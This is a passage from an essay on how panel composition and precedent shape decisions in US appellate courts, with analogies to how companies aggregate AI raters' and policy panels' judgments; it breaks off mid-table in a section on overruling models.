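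*Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025), the newest large study, suggests that the judges themselves have changed. It covers over 400,000 appeals and takes into account the party of the president who appointed the trial judge. In published cases after 2000, all-Republican panels were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a Democratic trial judge than a Republican one, and all-Democratic panels favoured Democratic trial judges by the same margin. The baseline reversal rate was about 37 percent.

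Cohen and Dehejia also found this pattern when they looked only at judges nominated before 2000. So new appointments can't fully explain it, and a court that had stopped replacing its judges in 2000 would probably have drifted anyway. The pattern was about as strong in uncontroversial cases as in ideological ones, which Cohen and Dehejia take as evidence that judges favour their own side's trial judges as well as its legal views.

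### Why would a colleague change a judge's vote?

The simplest explanation is that judges go along with their colleagues to save trouble. A dissent takes time to write and rarely changes the result, and it can sour relations between people who may work together for decades. Sunstein and colleagues mention talk of a tacit bargain among judges not to dissent unless they disagree strongly. A judge might also reason that two competent colleagues who agree on a case are probably right.

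An outnumbered judge may vote differently to go along with the majority, but that doesn't explain why the majority's votes also change. Republican appointees rejected industry challenges to environmental rules 27 percent of the time on all-Republican panels and 50 percent of the time when a Democratic appointee sat with them. The two Republican appointees could have outvoted that colleague, so they had no need to go along.

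Judges may be more restrained when they sit with an appointee of the other party because they fear exposure. If two judges want a result that the law does not support, the third can threaten to say so in a dissent, which might draw a higher court's attention. The main evidence is a 1998 study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, which Sunstein and colleagues discuss. Under the law at the time, courts had to accept an agency's reading of a statute if it was reasonable. When Republican-majority panels had a political motive to reject the agency's reading, they accepted it 33 percent of the time if all three judges were Republican appointees and 62 percent of the time if one was a Democratic appointee. Panels with a Democratic majority did not show the same pattern.

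The threat of exposure is only one possible explanation for those figures. The Democratic appointee may have persuaded the other two with an argument they had overlooked. Fear of exposure also doesn't explain why outnumbered judges change their own votes, which they do in most of the contested areas.

Persuasion could move both sides, and a study of specialist judges offers some evidence for it. Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, studied antitrust, environmental, securities and search-and-seizure cases and identified judges who specialized in writing opinions in each field. These specialists voted more ideologically than other judges, and their colleagues tended to move towards them. If judges simply went along with the majority, their colleagues' expertise should not matter.

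But it is hard to tell whether the specialist persuaded the others or just saved them work. Miller and Curry took account of who wrote the opinion, since judges might trade votes by supporting each other's opinions. They concluded that a simple exchange of votes was unlikely and that colleagues may have been sharing information. They also cite Hinkle's earlier finding that panel effects come largely from deference to the judge who writes the opinion. They concede that observational data cannot cleanly separate the explanations.

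The votes on abortion and the death penalty don't show which explanation is right either, because people with firm convictions are more willing to dissent but also harder to persuade. Several of these effects probably happen at once, since going along with the majority can't explain why majorities moderate, and the threat of a dissent can't explain why lone judges yield.

It also isn't clear which of a colleague's traits matter. Sunstein and colleagues found that in sexual harassment cases, female judges voted no differently from male judges, and judges who sat with a woman voted no differently from those who sat only with men. But Kastellec cites three studies which found that, in sex or employment discrimination cases, men were more likely to favour the plaintiff when a woman sat on the panel.

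### Is the assignment really random?

All of this work relies on random assignment to make the panels comparable. Chilton and Levy (2015) questioned whether assignment is random in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*. They obtained five years of calendars, listing 10,364 panels, from all twelve regional courts. They had a computer draw the same number of panels at random from the judges who had sat, repeated this 100,000 times, and compared the real panels with the simulated ones.

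In four of the twelve circuits, the political balance of the panels differed from what chance would usually produce. The Ninth Circuit, for example, had 505 panels without a Republican appointee, while the simulation predicted 442. Chilton and Levy used a lenient threshold that gave each circuit a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, but four or more false alarms would still occur less than 3 percent of the time.

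The result depends on what counts as a new panel. Some courts keep the same three judges together for several days, and Chilton and Levy's main analysis treated each session as a new draw. When they ignored repeat sittings within a week, only two circuits showed signs of non-random assignment, and at least that many would do so by chance about a third of the time. They still prefer the first method, because keeping some panels together longer than others is itself not random.

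The researchers don't suspect anyone of rigging panels. Courts have to schedule around holidays, judges' conflicts of interest and semi-retired judges' preferences, and they try to avoid giving any judge several heavy weeks in a row. If semi-retired judges are mostly Republican appointees, a rule about how many of them may sit together would change the political balance of panels without anyone intending it.

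Chilton and Levy note that they tested how courts form panels, not how courts assign cases to those panels. A surplus of all-Democratic panels doesn't bias a comparison with other panels unless the all-Democratic panels also get a different mix of cases, such as stronger discrimination claims.

Cohen writes that even the critics consider random assignment an adequate working assumption, but Chilton and Levy's own conclusion is more cautious. They urge researchers to be careful and say that some existing findings may need another look. Cohen and Dehejia checked their data and report that different kinds of panel received similar cases. The deviations from random assignment also look too small to explain effects that recur in every circuit and in each period Cohen examined. It seems safe to conclude that panel composition affects outcomes, but less safe to rely on the exact size of the effect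 in any one circuit.

### Raters who never meet

Many people who rate AI answers work alone and never learn what the others chose. But whenever a company takes the majority verdict of a few raters, that verdict can still depend on which raters were selected, as it can with a panel of judges.

But a panel effect needs some contact between members. Raters who can't see each other's choices won't moderate their views among people who disagree with them, or become more extreme among people who agree. They also can't correct each other. If one of three raters is a nurse who notices a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer, the other two can outvote her without hearing why she objected.

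Raters can influence other people's judgments without meeting them. An arbitrator who reads two raters' written explanations, as in Google DeepMind's STAR project, could be swayed by them much as a judge is by a colleague's draft. A company that pays or keeps raters according to how often they match the majority may also teach them to guess what others will say. Policy panels are the closest counterpart to a court, since their members discuss cases and have to keep working together afterwards.

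The percentages from courts should not be applied to any of these groups. Judges have legal training, life tenure and a public record to defend, and contractors are not appointed by a president whose party might help predict their judgments. Unlike people who study courts, a company can ask the members of a policy panel to write down their verdicts before they talk, which shows how each of them would have decided alone.

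## Do new panels follow what earlier panels decided?

Once a panel of a US court of appeals publishes a decision, later panels in the same circuit must follow it, even if all three judges are new and would have decided differently. Lee (2004), in *Horizontal Stare Decisis on the U.S. Court of Appeals*, quotes the Sixth Circuit's version of the rule from a 1985 case, under which a panel's decision stays in force unless an inconsistent Supreme Court decision requires a change or the circuit overrules it en banc. En banc review, which is rare, is a rehearing by all of a court's active judges, or by a large group of them in the biggest circuit.

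A published decision is binding precedent within its own circuit. In the other circuits it is only persuasive, so judges there may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. Persuasive precedents still carry some weight. Lindquist and Cross (2005), in *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory*, point out that judges tend to defer to other judges out of respect, or because they want the law to be the same in different places. They would not defer in this way to a newspaper editorial that made the same argument.

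A rule of precedent makes panels consistent with each other, but it doesn't make them representative of their court. Suppose again that a court's nine judges split five to four on a question. Without the rule, two panels drawn at random would give the same answer only about 52 percent of the time. If later panels follow the first, they all agree, but there is a 40 percent chance that most of the first panel came from the smaller side. The view of four of the nine judges would then be the law of the circuit until the full court or the Supreme Court overruled it.

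Judges can avoid following a precedent they dislike by distinguishing it (finding a factual difference that makes it inapplicable), relying on another precedent that supports the opposite outcome, or deciding that a recent Supreme Court ruling has undermined it. Lee also found dissenting judges who accused their colleagues of breaking the rule, which suggests that panels don't always follow it.

### Agreement looks like obedience

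When a conservative panel follows a conservative precedent, an observer can't tell whether the judges obeyed it or agreed with it. Counting how often panels follow precedents therefore reveals little about whether they obey them. To detect obedience, a researcher needs to know what the same judges would have done if they had been free to ignore the precedent.

In *The Role of the U.S. Courts of Appeals in Legal Development*, Hinkle (2013) made up for that missing information by comparing how judges use the same precedent in different circuits. Every published decision is binding in one circuit and only persuasive in the other eleven. If binding precedent constrains judges, their ideology should have less effect on how they use a precedent in its own circuit than elsewhere. Because each precedent appears under both conditions, such a difference couldn't be explained by binding and persuasive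 precedents being different sorts of cases.

She collected 15,517 published decisions from 1953 to 2010 that cited the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches and seizures. For every panel opinion from 2000 to 2010, she listed the earlier decisions that its author could have cited. This produced over 60 million pairs, each made up of an opinion and a possible precedent. An opinion typically cited only seven of the ten to fifteen thousand decisions available.

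Hinkle measured the ideological distance, on a scale from liberal to conservative, between the opinion's author and the middle judge of the panel that had set the precedent. She based each judge's position on the politics of the people responsible for the appointment. She used a legal publisher's labels to classify how the opinion treated each precedent it cited, counting "followed" as positive and labels such as "distinguished" or "criticized" as negative. She also accounted for the similarity of the two texts, the precedent's age and several other factors.

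| What the judge did | Binding compared with persuasive precedents | Effect of ideological distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the precedent | Binding ones were 75 times as likely to be cited | Weaker for binding precedents |
| Treated a cited precedent positively | Binding ones did slightly better when judge and precedent were ideologically close | None detected |
| Treated a cited precedent negatively | Persuasive ones were 80 percent more likely to get this treatment | About equally strong for both |

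Hinkle explains that the factor of 75 is not good evidence of obedience, because judges also know their own circuit's decisions better and can shape the circuit's law more directly by discussing them. Better evidence is that ideology mattered less for binding precedents. She compared precedents that were ideologically close to the opinion's author with distant ones (one standard deviation either side of the average). Closeness raised the chance of citation by 16 percent for persuasive precedents but only 4 percent for binding ones.

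Those are relative changes, though. Judges cite binding precedents so much more often that a 4 percent change in the chance of citing one is nearly 20 times as big in absolute terms as a 16 percent change in the chance of citing a nonbinding one. Whether ideology mattered less for binding precedents therefore depends on whether the change is measured in relative or absolute terms.

Judges were more likely to distinguish or criticize an ideologically distant precedent, and this effect was about the same whether the precedent came from their own circuit or another. Overall, they distinguished or criticized their own circuit's precedents less often than those of other circuits, by 1.6 to 2 percentage points. Hinkle argues that only the rule that circuit precedent is binding can explain this difference, because a judge who wanted to change the law would have more reason to attack the precedents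 that bind the judge's own circuit.

Her argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Judges rarely cite decisions from other circuits, so the few they do cite may be unusual. If a losing party relied heavily on such a decision, for example, the panel may have cited it just to explain the rejection. That would raise the rate of negative treatment for persuasive precedents even if judges felt no duty to follow binding ones. But a panel that wants to avoid an inconvenient binding precedent has to distinguish it, whereas it can simply leave out a persuasive one. This would raise the rate of negative treatment for binding precedents relative to persuasive ones.

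Hinkle's published article, *Legal constraint in the US courts of appeals* (2015), covers opinions from 1990 to 2010 and matches binding precedents with otherwise comparable persuasive ones. Unlike the dissertation, this stricter test found no sign that the rule constrained which cases judges cited. It did find consistent evidence that the rule constrained negative treatment, as the dissertation had.

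The article notes that negative treatment is easier to see than the choice of which cases to cite. Anyone who reads an opinion can see that it criticizes a precedent, but readers will notice that it left one out only if they already know the earlier cases or look for them. A company that told its policy panel to follow earlier decisions might have the same problem. Members might hesitate to contradict an old decision openly but still leave it out, as Meta's Oversight Board left out an early ruling on COVID-19 misinformation.

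### How often one circuit followed itself

Lee studied how later panels of the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, used the court's published precedents from 1995 and 1996 on criminal procedure and civil rights. KeyCite, a commercial citation service, labeled over 80 percent of the later treatments positive. Most of the negative ones merely distinguished the precedent, meaning the panel found that the new case was different enough for the precedent not to apply. The political makeup of the panels did not explain which precedents got negative treatment.

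A year later, in *Precedent Direction and Compliance*, Lee measured the same 499 citations differently. He classed each precedent as liberal or conservative by who had won, then checked whether the later case came out in the same direction. The two measures gave quite different results.

| Later opinions | Positive by KeyCite's labels | Same direction as the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 60.7% |
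| Published | 75.2% | 54.2% |
| Unpublished | 87.8% | 67.9% |

Both measures are imperfect. Suppose a precedent overturned a conviction because the police had searched a car without good reason. If the police in a later case did have a good reason, a panel that applies the precedent faithfully will uphold the conviction. Lee's second measure would wrongly count this as disobedience because the outcomes differ. KeyCite sometimes labels a later court's treatment of a precedent positive when someone reading the opinion closely would not. Lee relies on earlier work by Scott McClurg and Scott Comparato that found both errors, and concludes that the true rate of non-compliance probably lies between 19 and 39 percent.

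Most of the precedents in the sample were conservative, and so were most of the later results, largely because appeals courts uphold most convictions. The two would have matched about 55 percent of the time even if they were unrelated, so the observed 60.7 percent is only about 6 points above chance. The direction of the precedent made some difference, but not a large one. Panels reached a liberal result after 35 percent of their citations to liberal precedents and 24 percent of their citations to conservative ones.

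In published opinions, whether the cited precedent was liberal or conservative made no visible difference to panels with a Democratic majority. They reached a liberal result 43 percent of the time when they cited a liberal precedent and 46 percent of the time when they cited a conservative one. Republican-majority panels reached one 38 percent of the time after citing a liberal precedent and 26 percent after citing a conservative one. In unpublished opinions, panels of both kinds reached conservative results about five times out of six.

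Lee's explanation is that unpublished cases are mostly routine and leave judges little choice. That seems right for many of them, but panels choose what to publish, so published and unpublished cases may differ in more than difficulty. Unpublished opinions generally don't bind later panels. According to the LSE USAPP blog (2016), a majority can also leave an opinion unpublished to make review by a higher court less likely, which reduces its need to give way to a colleague who threatens to dissent.

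Lee began with citations, so his sample also excludes precedents that panels ignored. Ignoring a precedent may be the easiest way to avoid it, so this exclusion could make his figures overstate compliance, even if the outcome measure understates it. Still, the results hardly seem to show that new panels usually defy old ones. They suggest that a panel can cite a precedent approvingly and still have considerable freedom to decide who wins.

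### Writing for the full court

The rule lasts only as long as the full court supports it. In *Strategic Anticipation of En Banc Review in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Hinkle (2016) examined whether panels take their colleagues' views into account before any rehearing. From a set of 13,334 published search-and-seizure opinions, she analysed those from 1990 to 2010 and considered only precedents that bound the panel. To approximate what a judge might realistically consider, she narrowed the possible precedents by how closely their wording resembled the new opinion's.

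If a liberal panel in a mostly conservative circuit cites a liberal precedent, its colleagues can easily see it, but if the panel ignores a conservative precedent, they have to know or find the case to notice. Hinkle therefore expected panels to follow their own preferences more freely when the full court liked a precedent, because disobeying would then mean leaving it out.

The results mostly fit expectations. Panels were less likely to treat a precedent negatively if the full court was ideologically close to it. A panel's ideology predicted whether it cited a precedent, but only when the full court favoured that precedent. The full court's views also affected citation, but only when the panel was at least moderately close to the precedent.

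Hinkle describes all these effects as quite small, which is unsurprising because en banc review is rare and a single citation seldom provokes it. But if panels respond to their colleagues' views, new appointments to a circuit can change how panels use old precedents before the full court overrules any of them. *Institutions and Legal Consistency in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, a dissertation based on en banc rehearings and citation patterns, also favours an institutional explanation of consistency over a legalist one.

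A company's policy panel could respond to its wider membership in the same way, as long as the other members read its decisions and can overturn them.

### Does a longer record leave less freedom?

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to a series of authors who each add a chapter to the same novel. Later authors have to fit their chapters to more existing text, so they should have less freedom than the first. Critics reply that a long record gives judges more precedents to choose from, so a judge who looks hard enough can find one for almost any result. Lindquist and Cross tested both ideas with votes from the courts of appeals, measuring judges' freedom by how much ideology influenced their votes.

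They began with cases of first impression, in which the judges said no precedent settled the question. They compared 284 of these, from four circuits between 1984 and 1988, with 600 randomly chosen cases. To place the judges on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, they used lawyers' published descriptions of them.

In the ordinary cases, their estimates imply that a judge at the conservative end of the scale had about 1.6 times the odds of voting conservatively as a judge at the liberal end. In cases of first impression, the figure was about 3. This gap between the two kinds of cases was larger still in civil rights and civil liberties cases, but it wasn't statistically significant in criminal cases, where ideology had little effect for precedent to limit.

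Judges might call a case new so they can decide it freely. Lindquist and Cross think this is unlikely because other judges and lawyers would notice, and dissenting judges rarely disputed the label. New questions may also be harder than old ones. Even so, judges seem to have more freedom when there is no precedent.

Lindquist and Cross next tested whether judges' freedom keeps shrinking as precedents pile up. In 1961 the Supreme Court revived section 1983, a nineteenth-century civil rights law that lets people sue those who violate their rights "under color of" state law. Judges then had to decide whether this covered, for example, a private hospital that took government money or an off-duty police officer. Lindquist and Cross analysed 939 votes on such questions from 1961 to 1990 and divided them into three periods.

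Ideology continued to influence judges' votes. The estimated odds of a conservative vote were about 1.8 times as high for the most conservative judges as for the most liberal ones in the first period, and about 5 times as high in the third. These estimates control for five common kinds of case, such as suits against attorneys or private health-care providers. Some well-established patterns also reversed. Courts had consistently ruled against people who sued creditors under this law, but these plaintiffs began to do better in the 1980s.

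The evidence that ideology's influence grew is borderline, because the difference between the first and third periods only just passes a lenient significance test. There is much stronger evidence that ideology still mattered in the third period, which counts against the idea that each precedent leaves later judges less discretion.

It may not refute that idea, however, because once precedents settle the easy questions, people have less reason to bring those cases, and the ones that still reach the courts are harder. Lindquist and Cross raise this possibility, and the five common kinds of case did fall from half of the total to about 41 percent. Controlling for the kind of case can't fully correct for such a shift toward harder cases, since a suit against a hospital in 1985 may have been a closer call than one in 1965. So precedent could have reduced judges' freedom on every question it answered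 while the remaining disputes became more open.

A company that keeps a record of its panel's decisions should expect a similar shift. Staff will stop referring cases that the record clearly settles, so the panel may disagree more often over time even if the record is working well. Anchor items would help show whether the members' judgments had drifted.

### When the court above has changed

Lower courts also have to apply precedents set by the Supreme Court, whose membership changes too. The current Court might not have set some of these precedents, and *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Westerland, Segal and colleagues, 2010) examined whether lower courts still apply them.

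The researchers drew a random sample of 500 Supreme Court decisions from 1953 to 1990 and tracked how the courts of appeals treated them until 2000. Of the 10,198 treatments they analysed, about half complied with the precedent, a fifth were neutral, and nearly three in ten deviated from it, mostly by distinguishing it.

A panel's compliance depended on how far the Supreme Court had moved ideologically since it set the precedent. If the current Court was close to the majority behind the old decision, a panel had a 54 percent chance of treating the precedent positively and a 25 percent chance of treating it negatively. At the largest distances, the figures were 41 and 37 percent. Once the researchers took this into account, the panel's own ideological distance from the precedent made no detectable difference.

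One example is *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision that requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. By 1999 the Supreme Court was well to the right of the majority that decided *Miranda*, and a panel of the Fourth Circuit held that courts need not follow it. In 2000 the Supreme Court, despite its shift to the right, reversed the panel and kept *Miranda*.

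The circuit's own earlier treatments of a precedent mattered even more than changes on the Supreme Court. With everything else at its average, the chance of a positive treatment was 43 percent when the circuit had no earlier positive treatments, 64 percent when it had ten, and over 91 percent when it had thirty. The table shows both influences together.

| Circuit's earlier treatments of the precedent | Chance of positive treatment if the Supreme Court has hardly moved | If it has moved very far |
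|---|---|---|
| Average | 54% | 41% |
| Ten positive, none negative | About 70% | 58% |
| Eight negative, none positive | 39% | 28% |

Westerland and colleagues had not expected to find that earlier panels' decisions mattered. If panels cared only about what the current Supreme Court wanted, those decisions should have no effect. They suggest that circuits gradually learn how best to apply a precedent to new situations, and that later panels follow the approach their own court has taken.

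Some of the pattern may arise because some precedents are narrow. If a circuit has distinguished a precedent eight times, the ruling might seldom fit other facts, and a ninth panel would then probably distinguish it even without reading the eight earlier decisions. The researchers measured how complex and how divided each Supreme Court decision was, but not how widely its reasoning applied. The percentages therefore show how well a circuit's record predicts the next panel's decision, but they probably overstate how much the record influences it.

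More recent work suggests that the response depends on the court. Salam (2022), in *Ideological Determinants of Citations to Supreme Court Precedent Across the Federal Judiciary*, counted citations to Supreme Court decisions issued between 1969 and 2005. As the Court moved away from the views it had held when it set a precedent, the courts of appeals cited that precedent less, while the district courts, where federal trials take place, cited it more.

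The courts of appeals review district court rulings first, and those rulings rarely reach the Supreme Court. District courts also handle more cases in which the law is already clear. Either fact could explain some of the difference, though Salam counts citations, which don't show whether a judge followed the decision cited.

Federal judges seem to respond when the court above them changes, even though they have life tenure. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a policy panel whose company gets new leadership. The panel's written precedents might stay the same while its members start applying them the way they think the new leaders would prefer. Panel members who depend on the company for their next contract have more to lose than judges do, so they might respond more strongly, but the studies of courts can't show by how much.

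### Courts with other structures

The European Court of Human Rights and India's Supreme Court also decide most of their significant cases in panels smaller than the full court. They differ from the American courts of appeals in how long judges serve and who can change a precedent.

| | US courts of appeals | European Court of Human Rights | Supreme Court of India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical panel for a significant case | 3 judges | 7 judges | 2 or 3 judges |
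| Time in office | Life | One nine-year term | Until age 65 |
| Who can change a panel's precedent | The full court, or the Supreme Court | A Grand Chamber of 17 judges | A larger bench |

Judges on the European Court of Human Rights serve fixed terms, so the court's membership keeps changing. The court does not strictly have to follow its earlier judgments, but it normally departs from them only for good reason. If a seven-judge chamber might contradict an earlier judgment, it can hand the case to the Grand Chamber, which gives the court a single place to resolve such conflicts.

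India's Supreme Court has a stricter formal rule. A bench must follow the decisions of larger benches, and if it doubts a decision by a bench of its own size, it is supposed to ask for a larger one. But many benches of two or three judges sit at the same time, so two can easily reach conflicting decisions before either has read the other's. Judges also often join the court only a few years before they have to retire. Critics say the court's decisions are inconsistent as a result.

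In the American studies, panels follow a precedent most closely when it comes from their own court, when earlier panels have followed it and when the reviewing court still favours it. This suggests that Europe's single Grand Chamber might keep panels more consistent than India's many benches do. But the two courts also differ in their law, their workload and how they choose judges, and any of these could explain a difference in adherence.

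American researchers rely on judges being assigned to cases at random, which neither court fully does. India's chief justice decides which bench hears a case, and in Europe the judge from the country being sued normally sits on the panel. If two panels treated a precedent differently, the reason might be the cases they received rather than the judges or the court's rules.

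## Can decisions by changing panels form a coherent whole and still be corrected?

Panels can follow precedent and still contradict each other, because majority votes can be inconsistent even when each voter is consistent. Precedent can also make the result depend on which case came first. A company that wants its judgments to fit together has to deal with both problems without making its early mistakes permanent.

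### Three consistent raters and an inconsistent majority

Suppose a policy counts an answer as a violation only if it gives specific harmful detail and the user has no legitimate need for it. Three raters read a chatbot's explanation of how to open a certain kind of lock.

| Rater | Specific harmful detail? | No legitimate need? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
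| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater has applied the policy correctly, given their beliefs about the answer. But most of them find harmful detail, most find no legitimate need, and most find no violation. The answer passes if the company counts votes on the verdict, but is a violation if the company counts votes on each condition and then applies the policy.

In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) show the same pattern with three judges who must decide whether there was a contract and whether someone broke it. They call it the doctrinal paradox. With three raters and two conditions, the paradox arises only with the mix of opinions in the table. If raters judged independently and all combinations of answers were equally likely, that mix would occur in 6 of 64 possible cases, or about 9 percent. It would be rarer among raters who mostly agree.

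When a policy requires both conditions, counting votes on each condition instead of on the verdict can add violations but can't remove any. Anyone who finds a violation has affirmed both conditions, so a majority for the verdict guarantees a majority for each condition, but the reverse isn't true. A new manager who switched to counting by condition could therefore raise the violation rate with the same raters and the same answers, and it would look as if the raters had become harsher.

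Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, argue that neither way of counting is always better. They want courts to discuss the choice openly, including whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more, and then hold a "metavote" on the method. This advice should also apply to a policy panel, since the problem comes from how votes are added up and doesn't depend on legal training. A company would also need to record the raters' answers on each condition, because it couldn't recount later from the verdicts alone.

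The earlier article *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) seems to contradict this, because it claims that a court will be consistent from case to case if each of its judges is. The claim holds for a court with fixed members and a fixed way of voting, because the same people will keep giving the same answer to the same case. It stops holding when the members change. For example, if someone who agrees with Ana replaces Ben, the explanation of the lock becomes a violation on either count. Kornhauser and Sager also distinguish consistency from coherence, which depends on whether the judges have compatible ideas of what makes a body of law coherent.

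### When the order of cases decides the rule

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a policy panel has to choose among three standards for questions about lethal drug doses: always refuse, always answer, or judge each request by its context.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Always refuse | Always answer | Judge by context |
| Ben | Judge by context | Always refuse | Always answer |
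| Chloe | Always answer | Judge by context | Always refuse |

Someone who thinks vague rules are worse than either clear one would rank the options as Ana does, though her ranking may look odd. Two of the three members prefer refusing to answering, two prefer judging by context to refusing, and two prefer answering to judging by context, so whichever option the panel adopts, a majority would prefer another.

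Precedent ends the cycle, but arbitrarily. If a standard that loses a vote stays out of consideration, the standard that comes up last wins. When the panel first compares refusing with answering, refusing wins and then loses to judging by context. If it starts with answering and judging by context, it ends up always refusing. If it starts with refusing and judging by context, it ends up always answering.

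The order of ordinary cases can matter in the same way. Suppose one member would allow a slur in both a short story and a joke, another would allow it in neither, and the third would allow it only in the story. If the panel votes on each case separately, it allows the story and rejects the joke. But the first two members think both cases raise the same issue. If the story comes first and becomes a precedent, they extend it to the joke, and the panel allows both. If the joke comes first, the panel rejects both.

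The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such problems are hard to avoid. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no method of combining their rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it always gives a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, gives nobody the power to dictate the result, and compares two options only by how people rank those two. Training on pooled comparisons in effect uses Borda counts, which never rank options in a cycle but fail the last condition. *Five to Four* points out that critics of democratic majorities sometimes cite Arrow's result, and that if it implies that elected bodies are incoherent, it may imply the same about appeals courts.

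Panels can still be consistent under Arrow's theorem. Majority preferences can't cycle when there are only two options, or when the options run from lenient to strict and each member prefers standards closer to their own favourite. The problem in the example arises because Ana prefers both extremes to the middle. Cycles should be fairly unlikely if a panel only has to decide how harmful is too harmful, but they are more likely if it also has to weigh candour against kindness, or clear rules against flexible ones. Such a panel could give precedent less weight whenever there are three serious options, but then its decisions would start to cycle again.

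Changing panels can make the order of cases matter even when there is just one scale. *The Binding Force of Law*, a draft paper by Sigstad and Spamann, treats the law as the set of all rules that fit the decisions so far. Suppose panels have to draw a line on a harm scale from 0 to 100. One has condemned an answer that scores 60 and another has passed one that scores 30, so the line lies between those scores. If the next answer scores 45, a strict panel would condemn it, leaving only scores from 30 to 45 open, while a lenient panel would pass it, leaving only scores from 45 to 60 open.

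Either decision is consistent with every precedent and leaves later panels less freedom. But the standard can become strict or lenient depending on which panel happened to judge that one answer. Sigstad and Spamann also show that questions with more relevant factors need proportionally more precedents to settle them, so a norm about flattery might stay unsettled much longer than one about dosages.

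### Why obey a precedent you dislike?

A panel might follow a precedent it dislikes in the hope that other panels will follow the ones it likes. *Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls* (Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran, 2019) models this idea mathematically. Judges belong to two lasting factions, and each case goes at random to a judge from one of them. A decision that a judge considers wrong bothers that judge no matter who made it, and more so the further the case is from the judge's own dividing line between the two possible rulings.

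Their worked example can be restated in harm scores. A strict panel would condemn answers scoring above 40, and a lenient panel only those above 80. Two borderline answers, scoring 50 and 70, are equally likely to come up, and each panel is equally likely to judge them. When a panel disagrees with a verdict, its loss is the distance between the answer's score and the panel's threshold. The table compares what happens if each panel uses its own threshold with what happens if both use 60.

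| Answer | Who decides | Own lines: loss to strict, lenient | Shared line at 60: loss to strict, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Strict panel | 0, 30 | 10, 0 |
| 50 | Lenient panel | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| 70 | Strict panel | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| 70 | Lenient panel | 30, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Average | | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |

The compromise halves each panel's loss. The strict panel concedes the answer scoring 50, which it only mildly objects to, and gets the verdict it wants on the one scoring 70. The lenient panel makes the opposite trade. If all wrong verdicts were equally bad, neither panel would gain from this trade.

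The strict panel can still do better today by condemning an answer that scores 50. If there were only one case, each panel's best choice would be to ignore the compromise, whatever the other did. Cameron and colleagues therefore suppose that cases keep coming and that, once anyone breaks the compromise, both sides return to their own lines for good. A panel then keeps to the compromise if

δ ≥ c / (c + g)

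Here c is what the panel loses by deciding the present case against its own view, g is its average gain per later case from the compromise, and δ is how much it values the next case compared with this one, from 0 to just under 1. In the example, the panel loses 10 points now (c) and gains 5 on each later case (g). It must therefore give the later cases together at least twice the weight of the present one, which requires δ to be at least two thirds.

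The shared line also has to suit both sides, because if it is too close to one faction's ideal, the other does better by following its own. As a faction gains seats, it has less to fear from its opponents' decisions and becomes less willing to compromise, so a wave of like-minded newcomers could end a compromise that the old members had kept. Bustos and Garoupa (2024), in *How Does Court Stability Affect Legal Stability?*, model the opposite situation, in which nobody knows who will hold the majority later. Both sides may then prefer to leave a standard alone. In an earlier abstract, Garoupa and Bustos (2021) write that moderate standards tend to outlast extreme ones.

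A surprising prediction of the model is that compromise becomes easier to sustain when the factions disagree about a larger share of cases, because each side loses more if cooperation breaks down. Cameron and colleagues also expect more consistency in areas where cases are frequent. They offer both predictions for others to test, so neither is yet evidence about how courts behave.

Panels that can't reach a full compromise may still reach a partial one. The strict panel could agree to pass everything below 50 and the lenient panel to condemn everything above 70, leaving cases in between to whichever panel gets them. Each side gives up little in these early concessions and spares the other its worst losses. Cameron and colleagues think American search-and-seizure law may work like this, with agreement at the extremes and apparent chaos in the middle. A similar partial compromise might explain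 why a company's panels are consistent on flagrant cases but erratic on borderline ones.

### Could short-term raters keep such a bargain?

A rater who may judge hundreds of answers during a six-week contract would probably find it easy to care about two more cases. But most raters never see each other's decisions, so they can't tell whether anyone is keeping the bargain or respond if someone breaks it. One rater among hundreds also has almost no influence on what the others do.

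A known end date makes compromise harder to sustain. If all the raters leave on the same day, none of them has a reason to compromise on the last answer. The threat of retaliation then can't encourage compromise on the answer before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier answer. Raters who care how the chatbot behaves after they leave have a longer time horizon, but they would still have to believe that their successors, perhaps from another firm, would compromise in return.

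Cameron and colleagues describe a 1994 model by Rasmusen in which judges come and go. Each judge faces several old questions and one new one, and follows predecessors on the old questions so that successors will follow the judge's answer to the new one. The judges cooperate only because they especially enjoy seeing others write the opinions they would have written. Raters who never learn whether anyone followed them would probably get little of this enjoyment.

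*Why Stare Decisis?* gives a reason for precedent that doesn't depend on opposed factions. A court may be tempted to make the weak decision in the case before it, even if the tough one would be better as a general practice, and a binding precedent can commit the court to the tough one. This reasoning might apply to a policy panel under pressure to excuse a popular product, but it gives a temporary rater little reason to defer to earlier raters.

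So a company can't expect short-term raters to develop mutual respect for precedent on their own. If they follow earlier judgments, they will do so mostly because the company tells them to and checks. Mutual respect for precedent is more likely to develop on a standing policy panel, since its members can read each other's decisions, expect to face the same questions again and don't all leave at once.

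### Replacing a rule or adding to it

Later panels need a way to deal with a bad precedent. They can overrule it and replace the rule, or distinguish it by adding a new factual condition. Gennaioli and Shleifer modelled each method separately, using the same example of a dog that bites someone while off its leash. In both models, some judges favour dog owners, some favour victims and some are unbiased, and changing the law takes effort on the judge's part.

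*Overruling and the instability of law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models the rule as a cut-off on the dog's aggressiveness, measured from 0 to 1. Owners of dogs above the cut-off have to pay. A judge overrules only if the existing cut-off is far enough from the judge's own ideal to make overruling worth the trouble. Suppose the gap must be at least 0.2 and the best cut-off is 0.5.

| Cut-offs that pro-victim, unbiased and pro-owner judges want | What happens to the law |
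|---|---|
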